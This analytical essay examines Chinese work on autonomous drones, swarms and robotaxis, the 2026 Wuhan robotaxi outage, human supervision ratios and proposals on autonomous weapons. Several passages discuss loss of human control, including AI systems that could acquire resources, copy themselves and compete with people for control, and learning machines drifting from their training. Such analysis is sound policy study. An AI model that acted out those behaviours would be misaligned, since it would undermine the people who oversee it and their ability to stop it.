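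In their section on ethics, they regard job losses as unavoidable and want to move workers into services and new industries. They accept that technical failures and misjudgments by military systems will injure and kill people. They also warn that machines able to think independently could come into conflict with one another and with people, and that growing autonomy brings "a risk beyond human control".

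For military security, they recommend more military development. They argue that China should seize the "strategic commanding height" in this research and be able to "take the initiative to attack foreign threats". For the last point, they cite James Johnson's 2020 article on drone swarms and the risk of escalation, but they do not discuss escalation themselves.

#### Teaching machines altruism

They propose addressing the risk beyond human control by teaching machines cooperation, altruism and other human values early in their learning. They also write that machines that follow preset ethical standards could "eliminate the possibility of harming human society".

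The basic idea is reasonable, because it is easier to shape a system's behaviour while it is learning than to restrain it afterwards. Developers of large language models now routinely train them to follow ethical principles, which helps but has not eliminated harmful behaviour. Shi and colleagues give no training method, no definition of altruism and no test of whether a machine has learned it. The two works they cite for the proposal are general discussions of AI safety and ethics.

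The proposal also leaves open who should benefit from the altruism. Suppose designers reward each drone for its own result plus a share of the results of others:

total reward = own result + λ × (sum of the others' results)

λ sets how much weight the drone gives to the others' interests. If "the others" are only the rest of its group, a higher λ improves teamwork, which makes a group of attack drones more dangerous. The same rule restrains an attack if "the others" include everyone the drones might harm. Shi and colleagues mention cooperation and altruism together, as if they were one lesson, but a machine could learn to cooperate without learning to be altruistic. A weapon that can carry out the "saturated strike" they describe, in which large numbers overwhelm a defence, cannot be altruistic towards the people it targets.

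Another difficulty is that later training can weaken or overwrite what a neural network learned earlier, and these machines are supposed to keep learning on their own. Each system would need repeated checks throughout its life to confirm that it had kept its early lessons, and there would have to be a way to withdraw it if it changed.

Shi and colleagues may not have felt much need for detail, since they call harm from independently thinking machines "only a distant assumption" with current technology. That was a fair description of drones in 2021, but it is at odds with the rest of the article, where they urge China to build more capable groups of machines for war, which would bring such harm closer. They do not say how anyone would recognise that it was no longer distant.

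#### Recommendations

The practical recommendations are better than the ethical one. The most useful is a national platform to test unmanned systems, with work on "controllable intelligent evolution", trustworthy sensing and reliable cooperative control. It would place safety research in the kind of facility the national plan had already promised. Shi and colleagues also recommend a method for grading risks, a special committee to supervise cooperating systems, clear liability for makers and users, and qualification standards for the people who design and operate the systems.

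They propose entry standards and thorough quality inspections for civilian unmanned systems, but no equivalent for military ones. The systems most likely to kill people would therefore face the least scrutiny, unless the armed forces had their own rules.

### A path to general AI, without a theory of control

Two of the five, Chen Jie and Sun Jian, soon proposed a more ambitious goal for the same machines. *From Unmanned Systems to Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (Chen, Sun and Wang, 2022), published in the academy's journal *Engineering*, describes three stages of development. Machines first follow a fixed programme, then adjust to changes around them, and finally match or surpass people at many tasks. The paper calls this last stage the ultimate goal of AI research and a "promising path" to artificial general intelligence, meaning human-level ability across a wide range of tasks.

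This is very different from Pan's view in 2016 that machines were unlikely to surpass general human intelligence within 60 years. Chen and colleagues hope that a robot could develop a mind somewhat as a child does, by repeatedly sensing and acting in an unstructured world. So far, general ability has come mainly from software that has no body and is trained on huge amounts of text and images.

They are sometimes too optimistic about the machines. They cite the transport analyst Todd Litman for a prediction that by 2030 self-driving will be reliable and safe enough to displace most human driving, but Litman attributes that view to optimists and gives reasons to doubt it.

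They are more open about the gaps in research on groups of robots. Most research had dealt with single robots, less with swarms, and less still with groups that mix different kinds of machine. Researchers had worked out basic theories of controllability and observability for swarms, but only for identical members in orderly laboratory settings. A system is controllable if its operator can steer it into any desired state, and observable if the operator can work out its internal state from its outputs.

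A small example shows why controllability is not automatic. Suppose two identical drones receive the same command *u*, a position on a line, and each moves towards it at a speed equal to its remaining distance:

dx₁/dt = u − x₁ and dx₂/dt = u − x₂

Subtracting one equation from the other removes *u*:

d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = −(x₁ − x₂)

The gap between the two drones shrinks towards zero whatever the operator commands, so the operator can move the pair anywhere but can never send them to different places, even though both follow every command exactly. The members of a real swarm differ, learn and influence one another, which makes it much harder to find out which states the swarm cannot be steered into.

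Chen and colleagues ask what principles govern the control of complex swarms, which they consider key to understanding how large networks fail. They also worry that robots with "selfish interests" could exhaust shared resources such as energy or transport capacity, as herders overgraze a common pasture. This is a problem of aligning each robot with its group, but they do not ask how to align the group with the people outside it. Their open problems also omit the risk beyond human control that Chen and Sun warned of in 2021.

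## The forecasts and human control, checked against the record to 2026

The survey's dated forecasts cover only drones, and the first date, 2020, has passed. The public record, however, covers robotaxis better than military drones, because robotaxi companies publish figures on cities and distances for their shareholders, while armed forces publish very little about their drones that outsiders can check.

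### Drones

The survey's forecast for 2020 was level 7 or 8 on its ten-level scale. One of the clearest open demonstrations of a Chinese swarm is Zhejiang University's *Swarm of micro flying robots in the wild* (2022), in which Zhou, Wen and colleagues flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest. Each drone planned its path with its own camera and computer and broadcast that path to the others, so the group needed neither satellite positioning nor a central computer.

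The swarm fit the literal meaning of "distributed control", the name of level 8. But levels 6 and 7 require an opponent and tactics to replan, and the drones had neither. The swarm had in effect skipped two levels, which is mainly a problem with the scale.

A large drone swarm is not necessarily autonomous. In September 2024, a single computer controlled more than 10,000 drones in a show over Shenzhen. Each drone followed a path that the show's designers had set beforehand, so under the survey's definitions the control was automatic rather than autonomous.

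Military evidence is harder to judge. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a test in which, it said, one soldier could supervise more than 200 drones. One person cannot fly 200 aircraft by hand, so the drones must have done most of the flying themselves. But the broadcast did not establish how much of the flight engineers had scripted or whether a person would approve each target, so an outsider cannot assign a level of autonomy. Nor does a televised test show that ordinary units use such swarms.

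Routine civilian use is better documented and more modest. China's aviation regulator counted almost 2.2 million registered drones at the end of 2024, so Zhang and colleagues were right to expect wide use. Many of these aircraft do simple jobs, such as spraying crops along a mapped route. The EH216-S, a pilotless two-seat passenger aircraft made by the Guangzhou company EHang, is more ambitious. The regulator cleared two companies to operate it commercially in March 2025. It flies preset routes while staff on the ground monitor it.

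That is automatic control with a human on the loop, which the survey's chart predicted for 2020. The chart has therefore been more accurate than the levels, although carrying passengers this way took about five years longer. For 2030, the survey predicts drones that change their own plans, cooperate, and fly without human supervision. The bamboo-forest experiment achieved the first two on a small scale. The third depends on regulators as well as engineers, and regulators have so far kept human supervision in place.

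### Robotaxis: fleets and rides

Baidu (whose service is called Apollo Go), Pony AI and WeRide dominate the Chinese robotaxi business. Pony AI's figures come from its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide's come from *小马智行* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, which also covers Apollo Go in *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

| Operator | Fleet | Reach |
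|---|---|---|
| Apollo Go | Not published | 30 cities (October 2026) |
| Pony AI | 2,768 robotaxis (30 September 2026), with a target of 3,500 by the end of the year | Target of 20 cities by the end of the year |
| WeRide | Over 1,800 vehicles (31 July 2026) | More than 60 cities in 13 countries |

The companies' city counts overstate how widely they offer commercial rides. Apollo Go's count of 30 cities includes Dubai, where it sells fully driverless rides, but also London, where it is still testing on public roads, and Hong Kong, where it is testing driverless cars on the airport island.

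Rides are a better measure of routine use. Baidu reported 3.4 million fully driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025, or about 260,000 a week, and more than 20 million rides of all kinds by February 2026. This is far beyond the test drives that the survey reported.

Growth then slowed sharply. Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) put Apollo Go's total at over 23 million rides in August. Even if the total rose from 20 million in February to 24 million in August, the widest gap the rounded figures allow, Apollo Go added at most about 4 million rides in six months. At the pace of late 2025, it would have added nearly 7 million. Baidu (2026) left the quarterly number of rides out of its second-quarter results and instead reported a total of over 350 million autonomous kilometres, of which over 240 million were fully driverless. The slowdown was probably due mainly to the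 suspension of service in Wuhan, Apollo Go's largest driverless market.

The technology has also moved towards what the survey described. Pony now teaches its driving system basic skills first, then trains it further in simulation using reinforcement learning. The company argues that a system trained only on human driving cannot overcome the limits of that data, and that these limits matter most in rare, dangerous situations.

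Pony also reports that insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Insurers lose money if they underestimate accidents, so this is better evidence of safety than a company's own claims. It is still indirect, because premiums also reflect contract size and the insurer's wish to enter a new market.

### Who is watching the cars

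Robotaxis have no driver, but their operators employ remote assistants who help when a car gets stuck. Pony told investors in August 2025 that it expected to have one assistant for every 30 cars by the end of that year. At that ratio, it would need about 92 assistants at a time with its whole September 2026 fleet on the road.

Nobody can supervise 30 cars continuously. An assistant who looked at them in turn would see each one for two seconds a minute, and a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 800 metres between looks. In the survey's terms, the person is off the loop for the driving itself, and the passenger only sets the destination.

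But the assistant is not entirely off the loop, because the car can request help. The survey has no term for this role, which is closer to that of a doctor on call than to that of a commander or monitor. This example supports the Defense Science Board's objection that one machine can have different degrees of autonomy in different functions.

The transport ministry's trial guidelines of December 2023 call for closer supervision. They let fully driverless taxis use remote safety operators if the city consents, but require at least one operator for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Pony would need more than 900 operators on duty at a time. The two figures may describe different jobs, or local pilot rules may allow more cars per operator. Either way, the companies have a strong reason to increase the number of cars each operator handles. According to 东方财富网's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026), Pony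 and WeRide were both still losing money in the third quarter of 2026.

On-call help works only if the cars need it at different times. Suppose each of 30 cars needs three minutes of help every two hours. A single assistant is then busy for 90 of every 120 minutes, which is tight but possible. If all 30 cars stop at the same moment, the last passenger waits an hour and a half.

### The Wuhan outage

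On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars across Wuhan stopped where they were. There were more than 100 of them, according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Some stopped on elevated roads. Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Police said nobody was hurt.

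The police said a system fault was the likely cause, and months later Baidu had still not publicly explained the outage. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, gives the most specific account. It says the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimum risk" rule requiring each car to stop where it was. The commentary names no source for this, but it is consistent with the account of a passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), who was told by customer service that there was a network fault.

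If that account is right, the rule was reasonable for one car but dangerous for a fleet, because a hundred stopped cars can block a city's main roads. Stopping in a fast lane also does not minimize risk, however many cars do it. A broken link would also have cut off the remote assistants just when every car needed one.

Gioino compares the Wuhan failure with a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Traffic lights failed, and robotaxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, blocked roads and hindered emergency vehicles. The city's head of emergency management complained that police and rescue workers were having to move the cars themselves. In both cities, the whole fleet failed when something that all the cars relied on failed.

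Three Chinese government agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, responded by calling in officials from cities with robotaxis and telling local governments to review their own operations and improve safety monitoring. The government also stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities. Existing services elsewhere continued. This was at least the second permit freeze connected with Baidu. An earlier one, in late 2024, followed protests in Wuhan over taxi drivers' jobs.

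The review ended in late June, and permits resumed gradually, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), another Bloomberg report. Recovery was slower in Wuhan. Some residents could hail cars in outer districts from August, but in November local officials still described road tests in one development zone as preparation for a phased return to commercial service.

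The freeze shows that Chinese regulators can halt the expansion of an industry they want to promote. It is less clear what they learned from the review. Without a published cause, Baidu's competitors and the public cannot tell whether other fleets have the same weakness.

### Factories and robots

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 295,000 new industrial robot installations in China in 2024, more than half the world total and over five times the 56,000 that Pan reported for 2014. About 2 million industrial robots were in operation in China. These figures measure automation but are weak evidence of autonomy, because a welding arm that repeats one movement counts the same as a robot that plans its own work.

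Changying Precision, a maker of phone parts in Dongguan, became an early showcase for the unmanned factory. In 2015 Chinese state media reported that robots had cut its workforce from 650 to 60, with three people checking and monitoring each production line. Xiaomi opened a newer example, a phone factory in Beijing, in 2024. The company says that all key processes there are automatic and that the plant can run around the clock, with people still needed to maintain the equipment.

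"Key processes" is narrower than the survey's prediction that machines would carry out every process in a factory. The work left for people is mostly checking, repair and setting up the lines for new products. These jobs are few but hard to automate, because they largely involve handling what the designers did not foresee. People in such a plant are on the loop, much as the survey predicted drone operators would be in 2020.

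### Rules that ask for more autonomy and more control

Chinese rules keep a role for humans even as automation improves. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved the first two private car models with "level 3" automation. These cars drive themselves under set conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. On designated roads, one model may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing.

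The ifeng commentary describes a mandatory national standard for more advanced systems, whose final draft was ready in June 2026. Under the standard, when communication is unstable or remote help fails, the car must find a reasonable course of action with its onboard system and may not leave the problem to a remote assistant.

This rule makes the car safer by making it less dependent on people, which is close to the survey's position. If the lost connection was the cause in Wuhan, the rule is also the right lesson from it. But it covers only part of human control. An operator may not always be able to stop a car that can pull over safely without help, so a regulator needs to test for both abilities.

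A Chinese standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* in September 2025. The framework addresses loss of control more directly than the national plan, which only mentioned "robot alienation". It makes preventing loss of control one of its principles and describes the risk that AI systems could acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with people for control. Its remedies include keeping final decisions with people and being able to shut a system off in an emergency.

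The framework is guidance and has no legal force of its own. Its remedy, cutting the system off, is also harder to apply to a moving machine than to a chatbot, where it only ends the conversation. Cutting off a hundred cars at once would recreate the Wuhan outage, and a drone that switches off in flight will fall. An emergency stop for an autonomous unmanned system therefore has to be a manoeuvre that the machine can carry out by itself.

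### Autonomous weapons

China's most precise statement on human control concerns weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, it proposed banning "unacceptable" systems and regulating "acceptable" ones. It gave five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
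- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and can expand its abilities beyond what people expected.

Critics object that hardly any weapon would be banned if it had to meet all five criteria. An armed drone that chose its own targets would fall outside the ban if it had a working off switch. No competent army would want a weapon that it could not stop, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would place almost no new limits on China.

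The proposal would also restrict the weapons it does not ban. They would have to remain under human control, allow people to suspend them at any time, and comply with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. A narrow ban may be easier for the major military powers to accept.

This answers the charge that China would leave everything else unregulated, but it does not settle the main issue, because the proposal never specifies how much human control is enough. A commander who can recall a swarm but cannot see its targets can suspend it, but may not control what it attacks, and the attack may be over before anyone recalls the swarm.

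The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The expert group entered 2026, the last year of its mandate, without an agreed text. It was due to report to the convention's review conference in November.

That month Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released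 after the talks contained that commitment.

China's 2022 paper had already described acceptable weapons as highly autonomous but always under human control. On that reading, China's commitment would allow a swarm that selects its own targets, as long as one soldier can call it back. Bessent's version would require a person to take part in the decision to attack, but neither government has published it as a commitment.
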